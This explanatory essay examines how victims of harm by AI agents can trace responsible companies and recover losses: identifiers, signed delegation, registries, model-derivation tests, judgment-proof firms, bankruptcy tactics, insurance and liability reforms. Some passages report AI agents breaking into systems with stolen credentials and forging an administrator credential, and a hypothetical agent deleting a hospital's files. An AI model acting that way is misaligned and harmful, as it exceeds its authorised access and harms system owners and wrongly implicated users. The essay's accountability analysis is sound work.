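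When agents from several providers work together, each provider may have records of only its own part of the work. Srinivasan would require a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published a common format for tracing what agents do. An operator that runs downloaded model weights on its own machines holds the only log and can delete it.

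An account number does little to identify a person unless someone has checked who opened the account. Banks must make this check by law, but AI companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to do so. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify a person's government-issued identity document before using some of its models through the API. The provider, or a firm it hires, holds that record. It shows who opened the account but not who was using it on the night of the deletion. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with other people's credentials, so the account records alone would have pointed to innocent users. One agent also worked through an application that someone else was running on Modal, a cloud platform, so the network address was misleading too.

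### Identifiers and signed permission

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others could look up. This might include whom to contact about the instance and whether it had caused trouble before. The company that issues the identifier would hold the main record, and any system the instance visited could keep a copy. The hospital could then contact the issuer directly instead of matching times across different logs.

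A name that an agent gives itself proves very little. In the story about the internet connection, the agent that nobody acknowledged had called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". Permanent identifiers would also let websites track one person's assistant from site to site. The issuer could avoid this by using a new identifier for each task and revealing the customer only under a court order, but an act could then be traced only for as long as the issuer kept its list of which identifier belonged to which customer.

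Signed delegation makes a name harder to fake. The operator keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to sign a statement, such as that a certain agent may delete files more than seven years old from one client's archive until midnight. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the statement. When the agent passes part of the job to another agent, it can sign a narrower permission with its own key. The client can then follow the signatures back to the operator, and it has its own copy of the signed statements if the operator destroys the originals.

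Operators need a reason to make their agents traceable. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) favour limiting online platforms' ability to block agents that act for users, provided the agents meet certain standards, including clear authorisation from the user and records that others can audit. Under a scheme like this, traceability would help an operator's agents qualify for protected access to platforms.

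A valid signature shows only that someone with the key authorised the agent. OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key for one of the company's internal servers and used it to forge an administrator's credential, which the server accepted. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that permission was validly given. Signed delegation also works only when the agent requests access. The 40 instances might have presented valid signatures to the operator's clients, but they presented none when they broke into the hospital.

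### Registers

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties every AI system to at least one identified legal person. An entry would show who was answerable for the agent, which a log or a signature may not show. They want organisations to admit only registered agents.

soniafpearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, discusses a way to enforce this that Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center borrowed from the law of the sea. Providers would treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a nationality, presume it to be unlawful and refuse to serve it. The essay concedes that some providers would not comply, and that people could avoid the system with their own hardware or stolen credentials. The register would therefore mostly catch agents that were fairly law-abiding to begin with. It could still help the hospital, whose operator seems to have been careless and not especially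 secretive. A careless business that needs a host and paying clients would find it hard to stay unregistered if both insisted on registration.

A registry entry may also lead only to a company with no visible owner. Since March 2025, the US Treasury has not required companies formed in the United States to report their real owners to it. The hospital could sue the registered company but would need other records to find the company's owners.

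There is not yet a general legal duty to use these tools. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made agent identity a priority in an initiative it announced the following month. Srinivasan argues that much of the technology exists and that legislators now need to require its use.

### Which model was it?

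If the operator downloaded the weights, the hospital may find no host, account or registration. But if investigators recover a copy of the model from the operator's computer, they can test whether it derives from a known model.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Sally Zhu and colleagues, describes a method that compares two models' weights. Each layer of a model contains many small computing units, and shuffling these units along with their connections doesn't change what the model does. If two developers train models separately from different random starting points, there is no reason for similar units to be in the same positions. In a fine-tuned copy, similar units are usually in the same positions as in the original, because fine-tuning tends to change each weight only slightly.

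To test whether two models are related, an investigator can measure how closely their units match, then shuffle one model's units 999 times and measure the match each time. If the models are unrelated, the original order has only a one in 1,000 chance of giving the closest match. A fine-tuner could try to defeat this test by shuffling the units before releasing its version, so researchers also developed a test meant to withstand such tricks.

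Without the weights, investigators have to compare the model's behaviour with that of other models. In 2024 a team of students released a model, Llama3-V. The developers of a Chinese model, MiniCPM, noticed that Llama3-V could read characters from ancient bamboo strips. They had trained their own model on scans of those strips and had never published the data. The students withdrew their model and apologised. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence than matching weights, because few models have such a distinctive ability and a developer can make one model imitate another by training it on the other's answers.

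The label on a hosted model is not always reliable either. Irena Gao and colleagues reported in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) that 11 of the 31 commercial services they tested gave outputs measurably different from those of Meta's released weights. A host may have compressed the model to save money, for instance. In the hospital's case, the host could have introduced a fault that the developer's original did not have.

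Derivation tests do not identify who was running the model, because everyone who downloaded the fine-tuner's version has the same weights. A match could lead the hospital to the fine-tuner and the developer, but the hospital would still have to prove a claim against each of them.

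## What happens when the responsible company cannot pay or cannot be reached?

Even if the hospital traces the deletions to the operator and proves carelessness, it can collect only $50,000. That low limit also affects how much the operator will spend on safety beforehand.

### Why a company with little to lose takes too little care

Suppose the operator could build a practice copy of its clients' systems and test its agents there first. The test costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of the $30 million loss from 2% to 1%. It reduces expected harm (the size of a loss multiplied by its chance) by $300,000, so it is worth buying.

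The test isn't worth its price to the operator. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a company treats a liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to them. The operator would be paying $200,000, which it doesn't have, to cut its chance of losing $50,000 by one percentage point. That saves it $500 on average. If the fine-tuner could run the same test on its own version, it would save $20,000, a tenth of the test's cost.

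These figures assume strict liability, under which even a careful company pays for the harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, if a court would count the test as proper care, buying the test removes the whole 2% chance of having to pay.

| Company's assets | Average saving under strict liability | Average saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (the operator) | $500 | $1,000 |
| $2 million (the fine-tuner) | $20,000 | $40,000 |
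| $30 million or more | $300,000 | $600,000 |

The test becomes worth its cost to a company once it has $20 million of assets under strict liability, or $10 million under negligence. Shavell thinks the problem is milder under negligence for this reason, but neither rule gives the two small companies here enough incentive to test.

Companies like these also take on too much risky work. Without the test, the agents' expected harm is $600,000, but the operator's expected liability is only $1,000, so it would accept a job that earned it $10,000. It also has little reason to insure, because a fair premium for $30 million of cover would be $600,000, and only $1,000 of that would protect the operator's own money.

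Some economists doubt that limited assets always lead a company to take too little care. Mason and Swanson (1996), in *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation*, cite work by Beard and Posey showing that the company may even take too much. If it fails, the money it spent on care would otherwise have gone to its creditors, so it bears only part of the expense. This effect is small when accidents are rare. At a 1% risk of an accident, the $200,000 test still effectively costs the fine-tuner $198,000.

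A rich company behaves in much the same way if it expects to escape liability. A test like this one would save an API host $300,000 if the host were certain to pay for the accident. If the host thought a court had only a 50% chance of holding it liable, the test would save it $150,000, which is less than the test costs, so the host would not buy it. Anything that makes a company hard to sue therefore weakens its incentive to take care.

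### What polluters did

The best evidence comes from industrial pollution, because American factories have had to report their toxic releases for decades. Before the Supreme Court decided *Bestfoods* in 1998, federal appeals courts in different regions disagreed about when a parent had to pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's site. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so, while others did so only if they could pierce the corporate veil. The Supreme Court ruled that control alone was not enough, which gave parents new protection in regions where it had been enough and changed little elsewhere.

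Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups before and after the ruling, using a sample of almost 7,000 parent companies. Over the next five years, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5–9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. Those plants also cut back by 15–17% on pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. They did not produce more, so higher output does not explain the increase in releases. The effect appeared mainly in subsidiaries with weak finances, as Shavell's theory predicts.

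Akey and Appel's 2018 draft reports no increase at plants without a parent company. A regional change in the economy or in public attitudes should have affected those plants too, so it is a less likely explanation for the pattern. The data have weaknesses, because companies report their own releases and nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution. The researchers also measured the change on a logarithmic scale, so the total weight of waste did not necessarily rise by 5–9%.

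It is also hard to tell why the parents changed their behaviour. After *Bestfoods*, a parent that ran a plant's environmental affairs itself could still be directly liable. Some parents may therefore have stopped giving their subsidiaries expert help to avoid this liability, rather than deciding that pollution would now cost them less. Either explanation fits the increase in pollution, but each would call for a different remedy.

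Groups may also put their most dangerous work furthest from the parent. Lee and Bansal (2024), in *Sweeping it under the rug*, studied 7,400 American sites owned by the 67 largest chemical groups headquartered in the United States. They counted a site as polluting if it appeared in the federal register of toxic releases. In their statistical model, a site that the parent ran directly had a 14.4% chance of being polluting, compared with 20.8% for a site belonging to a subsidiary four layers down. The difference was larger for groups headquartered in states with strict environmental policies, where the chance rose from 14.3% to 33.6%.

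Lee and Bansal followed 1,186 polluting sites from 2010 to 2019. Each extra corporate layer between a site and its parent company was associated with 39% more emissions, weighted by toxicity.

The raw counts show a less regular pattern than the model. Sites three layers down were no more likely to be polluting than the parents' own sites (12.7% in both cases), and only 64 sites were four or more layers down. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, since head offices sit at the top of a group and factories below them. The stronger pattern in strict states suggests that avoiding liability played some part, but the study cannot prove it. A group may also add layers because its factories already pollute.

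A large company can also leave the dangerous work to a small independent one. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, examined the small firms that entered American industries between 1967 and 1980. They linked an increase in small companies in hazardous industries to stricter liability for diseases that appear years after exposure.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes an extreme case. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant floor, and waste went illegally into the James River in Virginia. The authorities fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, which it never paid because it was worth $32. A federal judge fined Allied $13.2 million in 1976 for waste it had discharged into the river itself, but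 later reduced the fine.

Later evidence on this kind of outsourcing is mixed. Austin and Alberini (2001) found that where states imposed strict liability for pollution, small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but had not necessarily grown in number.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Factories release waste every day, so researchers can measure a change of a few percent. AI accidents are rarer and less consistently reported. Nobody has yet compared AI subsidiaries before and after a change in their parents' liability. Lee and Bansal suggest that corporate groups might keep AI away from their established businesses for the same reasons, but they did not test this.

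AI harms also often lack the long delay that Ringleb and Wiggins emphasise. A worker exposed to a carcinogen may fall ill 20 years later, which gives the employer time to close down or move its assets. The hospital, by contrast, notices its missing files the next morning. Some AI harms do emerge slowly, such as those from years of biased hiring decisions, and the older evidence is more relevant to them.

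The tendency of companies with few assets to take less care probably transfers best to AI, because it does not depend on the technology. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas companies to avoid liability through bankruptcy. Small companies' environmental records improved substantially, and most of the production they gave up went to larger companies with better records. This suggests that in an AI supply chain, small operators and fine-tuners will take the least care, and a developer with billions to lose will take more. Small AI companies are also cheap to start, because they can rent the computers and the model, while a chemical company needs a plant.

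### The Texas two-step

A rich group can also try to leave its past liabilities with a company created to hold them. In a "Texas two-step", a company uses a Texas law to divide itself into two new companies, one of which takes the business and the other the lawsuits. The second company then files for bankruptcy, which automatically halts the lawsuits against it, and asks the court to halt related lawsuits against the rest of the group. Georgia-Pacific, which makes paper and building products, was the first to try this, in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit ‘Two-Step’ Bankruptcy* (2026). It put its asbestos liabilities into a company called Bestwall.

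Johnson & Johnson has tried three times to use bankruptcy to resolve claims that its talcum powder caused cancer, which it denies. In October 2021 it divided a subsidiary to create LTL Management, which was responsible for the talc claims and had some promises of funding but no operating business (Mayer Brown, *Opinion Alert*, 2023). The federal appeals court in Philadelphia dismissed LTL's bankruptcy in January 2023 because the company was not in financial distress. The court called LTL's $61.5 billion funding agreement with Johnson & Johnson "not unlike an ATM disguised as a contract" (Reorg, 2023).

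LTL filed again within hours of the formal end of its first case, this time with around $30 billion in funding from its direct parent alone. LTL's chief legal officer admitted that it had agreed to less money to answer the court's objection. The courts dismissed the second case too, because LTL still was not in financial distress. The test therefore gives a corporate group that wants to use bankruptcy a reason to promise its victims less money, since promising them plenty would rule bankruptcy out.

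In its third attempt, Johnson & Johnson set up Red River Talc in Texas and offered about $9 billion to settle roughly 90,000 claims, according to The Texas Lawbook. Judge Christopher Lopez dismissed the case on 31 March 2025. Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson’s “Red River” Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) explains that the plan would have ended claims against companies that were not themselves bankrupt, even for claimants who had not agreed. The Supreme Court had ruled that out in 2024, in a case about Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. Judge Lopez also objected that the company had given thousands of claimants an unreasonably short time to vote.

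Other courts are more tolerant. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for Virginia and its neighbouring states ruled on DBMP, a solvent company created by a two-step to hold asbestos claims. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026) reports that the majority did not think such a bankruptcy was automatically in bad faith, and refused to let three claimants pursue their cases outside it. Judge King, dissenting, thought every two-step was in bad faith. The law firm Thompson Coburn describes a growing split between the appeals courts. The US Supreme Court could have addressed the split in the Bestwall case, but declined to hear it on 1 June 2026.

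An AI group could try something similar with claims about a model it had retired, leaving its current models and customers in a separate company. Delaware, where OpenAI's companies are registered, has let limited liability companies divide in this way since 2018. This would be less useful than it was for asbestos, because American bankruptcy law lets courts send future asbestos claims to a trust but has no such provision for AI. The Purdue ruling would also stop the group from forcing claimants to give up their rights against the parent. Insolvency law may let creditors undo a division that left the new company unable to pay its debts.

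Even an unsuccessful two-step can delay payment. Bestwall has been in bankruptcy for nine years, and a victim who needs money now may accept a poor settlement rather than wait. Because of the legal costs, a company is unlikely to try this over a single $30 million claim, but it might over a thousand of them.

### Insurance that leaves out AI

A small company can pay a large claim if it has enough insurance. But an ordinary business liability policy might not have covered the hospital's loss even before insurers began worrying about AI. The standard American policy covers damage to tangible property, which by definition excludes electronic data. The operator would need a separate policy for cyber incidents or professional mistakes, with a high enough limit.

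Insurers can now use standard wording to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts policy forms used by many American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, and another applies to a company's products and completed work. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, for any actual or alleged use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. These exclusions apply only if an insurer adds them to a policy, so whether an operator is covered depends on its own policy.

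Insurers worry most that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. They can cope with unrelated car crashes because only a few of their customers crash on the same day. If one update makes 10,000 businesses' agents delete the wrong files, the claims all arrive together. Some specialist insurers sell AI cover, and an insurer that inspects a company's testing can charge careless customers more. Shavell warns that without such inspections, insurance may make a company less careful because the insurer bears the loss.

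A company without insurance or cash may have only its own shares to offer. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition service from billions of photographs found online, could not afford to pay the people who sued it over privacy. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave them a claim to 23% of the company's value, a stake then estimated to be worth about $52 million. The amount they receive may depend on how well Clearview's business does, even though they had sued to stop it.

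### Developers in other countries

Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands also fined Clearview a total of more than €90 million between 2022 and 2024, and have had great difficulty collecting. In response to the Dutch fine, Clearview said that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, partly because the fines had achieved so little.

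In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked two companies of the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data they collected and where they kept it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

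The Italian competition authority later had more success with a different complaint, that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about false answers. It closed that investigation around the start of 2026, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. A foreign developer that wants customers in a country has some reason to cooperate with the authorities there, but this helps a regulator seeking a change in behaviour more than a hospital seeking $30 million.

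In the United States, the hospital would first have to show that its local court had power over the foreign company. Robert Nicastro lost four fingers in a metal-cutting machine at work in New Jersey. The English manufacturer sold its machines through an independent American distributor. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that he could not sue the manufacturer in New Jersey, because it had not directed its business at that state. This defence would be difficult for a foreign developer that sells API access to customers in California, but a developer that posted its weights online for anyone to download would have a better chance.

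Even if the hospital won the case, it might not collect any money. The United States and China have no treaty that requires their courts to enforce each other's civil judgments, and Chinese courts have enforced only some American ones. The hospital could instead look for the developer's property in the United States, including money that American customers owed the developer.

### Weights without customers

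DeepSeek had released the weights of its R1 model days before Italy acted. The Italian order was about DeepSeek's handling of users' data, and people could still download the model and run it themselves. By the end of that month, American companies, including Microsoft, were offering R1 on their own computers. This partly helps victims, because a local host with money may be easier to sue than the developer. But if the operator runs the downloaded model on its own machines, there is no separate host to sue.

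A developer that gives away a model's weights loses control of the copies and usually has no list of the people who hold them. If it discovers a dangerous fault a year later, it can post a warning but cannot send one to every user.

Developers that release a model for free also can't build the cost of its harm into the price. Suppose a model causes an average of $5 of legally recoverable harm per customer. A developer that sells access can add $5 to the price and use the money to pay claims or buy insurance. A developer that charges nothing has to find the money elsewhere. A university laboratory or a lone programmer may have none, though a company such as Meta, which released the Llama models, had ample money from other businesses. This is a reason to worry about who can pay, but it doesn't show that open models do more harm than closed ones.

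### Claims that never reach a court

Even a solvent company nearby can be hard to take to court if the victim has agreed to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute. In 2025, OpenAI's US consumer terms required arbitration unless the user opted out within 30 days, and barred users from joining together in a class action. The US Supreme Court upheld a similar ban on class actions in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Without a class action, few people will pursue a $200 loss, even if a million others have lost the same amount.

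At a US Senate hearing in September 2025, a mother said that Character.AI had forced her family's claim into arbitration under terms that her son had accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. Character.AI denied asserting that its liability in her case was limited to $100. American courts often let minors withdraw from contracts, but a family may first have to spend months arguing about whether a court or an arbitrator should decide if the minor can withdraw.

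The hospital never agreed to any terms with the four companies, so it would not normally have to arbitrate. It should still check whether it has an account with the host for some other purpose. When a man sued Disney over his wife's death after a meal at a restaurant in a Disney complex, Disney argued in 2024 that he had to arbitrate, partly because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. Disney dropped the argument after a public outcry, so the court never ruled on it.

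Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a trial, and a company can owe a great deal in fees if thousands of claimants file at once. But the proceedings are usually private, so one victim's evidence about a faulty model may never reach the next victim. Users' agreements do not bind public authorities, which is one reason lawsuits such as Florida's and California's matter to people who cannot easily sue.

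### Penalties that cost less than the precaution

Public authorities can also punish a company that no victim has managed to sue, but some penalties are small. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, which even the smallest developer subject to the law's heavier duties earns in about 18 hours. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law signed in December 2025, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

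The threat of a penalty is weaker still because some violations go undetected. Suppose a required safety review would delay a launch and cost a developer $5 million in sales. If the regulator catches one such violation in four, a $1 million penalty for skipping the review has an expected cost of only $250,000. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make skipping the review unprofitable. Bad publicity and the risk of private lawsuits add to the cost of skipping it, although nobody can say by how much.

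European fines can be much larger. The AI Act's 3% limit would allow the Commission to fine a model developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. The Commission does not have to impose the maximum, as its fine against X showed. A fine of any size is also of little use against a company with no assets in Europe.

American penalties can also become large when a court counts many violations. California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state is using against OpenAI, allows up to $2,500 per violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under that law and a related one on false advertising, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the rate at $1,250 per violation and counted well over 200,000 violations. If California proves that OpenAI misled the public about its testing,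 the total penalty could depend much more on how many misleading statements the judge counts, and how many people they reached, than on the $2,500 limit.

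## Which changes to liability law would close the gaps?

Suppose the hospital's lawyers find messages showing that the developer knew its model sometimes broke into other organisations' systems. The jury assigns 40% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the fine-tuner, 20% to the operator and 10% to the host. The amount the hospital receives still depends on a rule unrelated to how careful anyone was.

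| Company | Share of the loss | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $12 million | $12 million | $22.36 million |
| Fine-tuner | $9 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Operator | $6 million | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Host | $3 million | $3 million | $5.59 million |
| Total for the hospital | | $17.05 million | $30 million |

The last column assumes that the court requires the developer and the host to pay the $12.95 million that the small companies cannot, split in proportion to their fault. Under several liability, the hospital does not recover that money.

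California would already let the hospital collect everything, but many American states have abolished or restricted joint and several liability. Restoring it would be a simple reform to draft, but it would not help a claimant who cannot prove that any solvent company was at fault. Several of the proposals below are meant to lighten that burden of proof.

### Companies that share the bill

In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) imagined a driverless car that hits a pedestrian even though its designers had instructed it to avoid people above all else. Nobody can find a defect. If a court made the carmaker pay, the carmaker could not recover anything from the sensor supplier without evidence that the sensors were faulty.

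Vladeck proposed making all the companies that designed, programmed and built the car jointly liable, without proof of fault. He borrowed the idea from the FTC's common-enterprise cases, but required only that the companies had worked towards a common end, not that they functioned jointly. He called this "court-compelled insurance" and argued that the companies could spread the cost through their prices. He also thought it better to spend money on injured people than on lawyers and experts. He suggested that Toyota may have settled hundreds of claims about cars that accelerated by themselves because fighting each one would have cost more, even if it won.

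The companies that supply an AI agent's parts work together less closely than those that supply a car's. A carmaker chooses its sensor supplier and can test the parts together, whereas an open-weight developer may never have heard of the operator. If sharing a goal were enough to make companies jointly liable, a company that did nothing wrong could owe millions for harm caused by companies it doesn't know. Vladeck limited his theory to accidents that nobody can explain, so it would not apply once a jury had divided the fault as above.

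The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed a narrower rule in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). The rule covers companies that cooperate, usually by contract, to supply different elements of a "commercial and technological unit". If the victim can show that at least one element caused the damage in a way that makes someone liable, but can't show which element it was, all the potentially responsible companies are jointly and severally liable.

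The group's example is a burglar alarm that fails to alert the police. One company made the alarm, another made the smart-home equipment it plugs into, and a third runs the software platform. All three have agreed by contract how their parts work together and how to market them. The homeowner could sue all three without knowing whose part failed. The internet provider would normally be outside the unit, because the equipment works with any connection, but it could be included if the companies sold its service as part of the package.

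The experts worried that companies might otherwise split a product into separate components to obscure the cause of a failure. They argued that a victim should not bear that risk when a single company could just as well have supplied all the components. The companies can also agree beforehand on how to divide the cost of accidents.

The hospital's four companies probably do not form a unit. The fine-tuner downloaded the weights under a public licence, the host would run almost any model, and nobody marketed the parts together. The rule would more easily cover a company that sells an agent under a joint brand with its model supplier. The company could drop the brand to escape the rule, though courts would also consider how far the parts depend on each other and whether the companies supply them exclusively for that combination. Much of this evidence is in contracts that the victim would have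 to obtain through the court.

Two of the group's other recommendations would help the hospital more. If a defendant had no logs, or refused reasonable access to them, the court would presume the facts the logs should have proved, unless the defendant disproved them. The group also recommended compensation for damage to data in some circumstances, including when the damage interferes with someone's property rights in the computer that stores the data. This would help the hospital if it kept its records on its own servers.

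### One company pays first

If a statute required one company to compensate all the victims and left it to recover the money from the other companies involved, victims could avoid much of the argument about fault. In a 2020 study for the European Parliament, Bertolini proposed choosing the party best placed to identify a risk, control it and manage its cost, for instance through insurance. Legislators would choose separately for different kinds of AI system.

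The Expert Group proposed a related rule for technology that can typically cause significant harm. The operator with more control over the risk would be strictly liable, whether that was the "frontend" operator, who decides to use the technology and benefits from it, or the "backend" operator, who keeps defining its features and providing essential support. This rule is sensible in principle, but the victim might have to argue about control before knowing whom to sue. A statute that names the liable party avoids that problem.

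The choice of party greatly affects how much the hospital recovers and how the loss is divided. If the statute named the agent operator, the hospital would get $50,000 from it. If the statute also barred claims against the others, the hospital would be worse off than it is now. If the statute named the host, the hospital would receive all $30 million. The host could then recover $12 million from the developer and $2.05 million from the two small companies, and would bear the remaining $15.95 million. If the developer paid first instead, it would recover at most $5.05 million and bear at least $24.95 million.

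The host could fairly complain that it would lose more than five times its share. But it would know in advance that it would have to pay first, and could charge customers for the risk or require them to carry insurance. Nuclear power provides a precedent, since international conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable for an accident and require it to have insurance or other funds available. This works partly because nobody can run a nuclear plant without the authorities knowing. A regulator could similarly license large hosts, but it would not know about someone running downloaded weights at home.

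### Strict liability and punitive damages for developers

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then have to pay for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, even if they had been careful.

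Negligence cases usually depend on whether the defendant omitted a specific precaution, such as a standard test. A judge is unlikely to decide that a developer should have spent another year on safety research. Strict liability makes the developer consider that question itself, because it must pay for accidents the research would have prevented.

American courts generally treat an activity as abnormally dangerous only if it remains highly risky even with reasonable care and is not in common use. AI companies would point out that more than a billion people use AI. Weil's supporters could answer that very few organisations train the most advanced models, just as few people blast rock although everyone uses roads. They would still have to show that the risk remains high even when developers take reasonable care.

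Weil's other change deals with disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion, and the fault that deleted the hospital's files also had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The developer could never pay the last $900 billion, so liability would not cover $900,000 of the expected harm. If the same fault had a 1% chance of causing a loss like the hospital's, a court could make up the difference by adding $90 million in punitive damages whenever that loss occurred. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that condition for these cases.

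The calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of the disaster were one in 100,000, the award would be $900 million. The approach also faces constitutional problems. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Weil can rely on *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which several justices considered the harm that the defendant's conduct could have caused. A court could adopt strict liability for AI without new legislation, but the punitive damages would be much safer from legal challenge if a statute authorized them.

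The threat of a lawsuit also cannot make a developer take enough care when a catastrophe would cost far more than the developer is worth. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model contributes to a $400 billion catastrophe. The post argues for penalising the risk itself before any harm occurs, as regulators penalise unsafe practices at nuclear plants. Weil's punitive damages are meant to solve the same problem by charging the developer for the risk of catastrophe while it is still solvent, but they work only if a smaller accident comes first and the victim wins the case.

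### Free models and small companies

Strict liability would be hardest on developers that give away their weights, because they cannot monitor the downloaded copies or charge for the risk. If liability were also joint and several, the developer in the hospital's case would pay an extra $10.36 million because two companies it had no dealings with could not pay their full shares.

Some developers would probably stop releasing weights. Small fine-tuners would then depend on a few companies' APIs, and universities would lose models they can inspect. These are real losses, but under the current arrangement, people such as the hospital's patients bear part of the harm from a free model.

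Legislators could limit an open-weight developer's strict liability to dangerous behaviour already present in the version it released. The fine-tuner would be liable for any dangerous behaviour it added, and running both versions many times would help a court determine which party introduced the behaviour. The hardest case is a fine-tuner that removes the safeguards, because the developer did not remove them, but developers now know that someone will.

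If large developers and hosts may have to pay their customers' share of a loss, some start-ups would also find it harder to get access to a model, because developers and hosts would want to know which customers are careless or uninsured. This is partly a benefit, because a host can refuse a reckless operator before any case reaches court. However, a host may exclude every small customer because that is cheaper than checking each one.

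### Making shareholders pay

Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a more radical change in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). If a company could not pay the people it had injured, its shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their holdings. Shareholders would still have limited liability for debts to banks, suppliers and others who had agreed to deal with the company.

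Suppose two people own the agent operator, one holding 60% of the shares and the other 40%. Under several liability, the operator owes the hospital $6 million but can pay only $50,000. The owners would owe the remaining $5.95 million in proportion to their shares, so the first would owe $3.57 million and the second $2.38 million. If a parent company owned all the shares, it would owe the whole $5.95 million, and the hospital would not have to pierce the corporate veil or prove that the parent had interfered.

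The classic defence of limited liability is Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel's *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985). Easterbrook and Fischel argue that if investors could lose everything they own, they would have to watch the company's managers closely and check that the other shareholders were rich enough to pay their part. Shares would no longer have a single market price, because creditors would pursue rich shareholders first, making a share worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one. Investors would also avoid spreading their money over many companies, because each new holding could ruin them. Companies might turn down worthwhile but risky projects.

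Hansmann and Kraakman replied that most of this argument assumes that each shareholder might have to pay the whole debt. If each owes only a fixed proportion of it, nobody needs to know how rich the others are. If a company worth $1 trillion failed owing $100 billion to accident victims, an investor with $10,000 in it would lose that money and owe another $1,000, which is unpleasant but not a reason to avoid the stock market.

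Two historical examples offer some support for making shareholders liable for company debts. California made shareholders liable for a proportionate share of company debts until 1931, and the economist Mark Weinstein found no noticeable change in share prices when the state ended the rule. American Express had shareholders with unlimited liability until 1965, and investors traded its shares without apparent difficulty. Neither example involved claims on the scale an AI disaster might produce.

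Easterbrook and Fischel accepted that limited liability lets companies shift some risk onto people who never agreed to bear it, and they thought courts had better reasons to pierce the veil against a parent company than against ordinary investors. A statute that applied the proportional rule only to corporate parents would therefore avoid much of their argument. It would also be the most direct fix for AI corporate groups, because a developer could no longer avoid liability by placing a dangerous activity in a subsidiary with few assets.

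Collecting from public shareholders would be difficult because brokers often hold shares for investors in dozens of countries, and shareholders could sell when they heard of an accident. Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owned shares when victims sued, or when managers first realised that claims were very likely, if that came earlier. Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that the shares would move to investors whom courts could not reach. A parent company that owns all the shares is much easier to find. But the hospital would recover little under this rule if the operator's owners were two people with little money.

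### Insurance before the agent starts

Compulsory insurance affects the companies with the least to lose, which tend to be the least careful because they couldn't pay large damages anyway (the judgment-proof problem). The Expert Group considered it more suitable when the possible harm is more severe or frequent, and when the operator is less likely to be able to pay.

In the earlier example, the operator had no reason to buy the $200,000 test. If it had to insure the whole $30 million loss, a fair premium would be $600,000 without the test and $300,000 with it, so the test would save more than it costs. The insurer can offer the lower premium only if it checks that the operator ran the test.

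An operator that earns $10,000 a job could not afford either premium. If the figures are right, that is the proper result, because its agents cause far more expected harm than the work is worth. But insurers have little experience of AI accidents and may overcharge harmless businesses. Easterbrook and Fischel raised a similar concern that insurance requirements can keep new companies out of a market.

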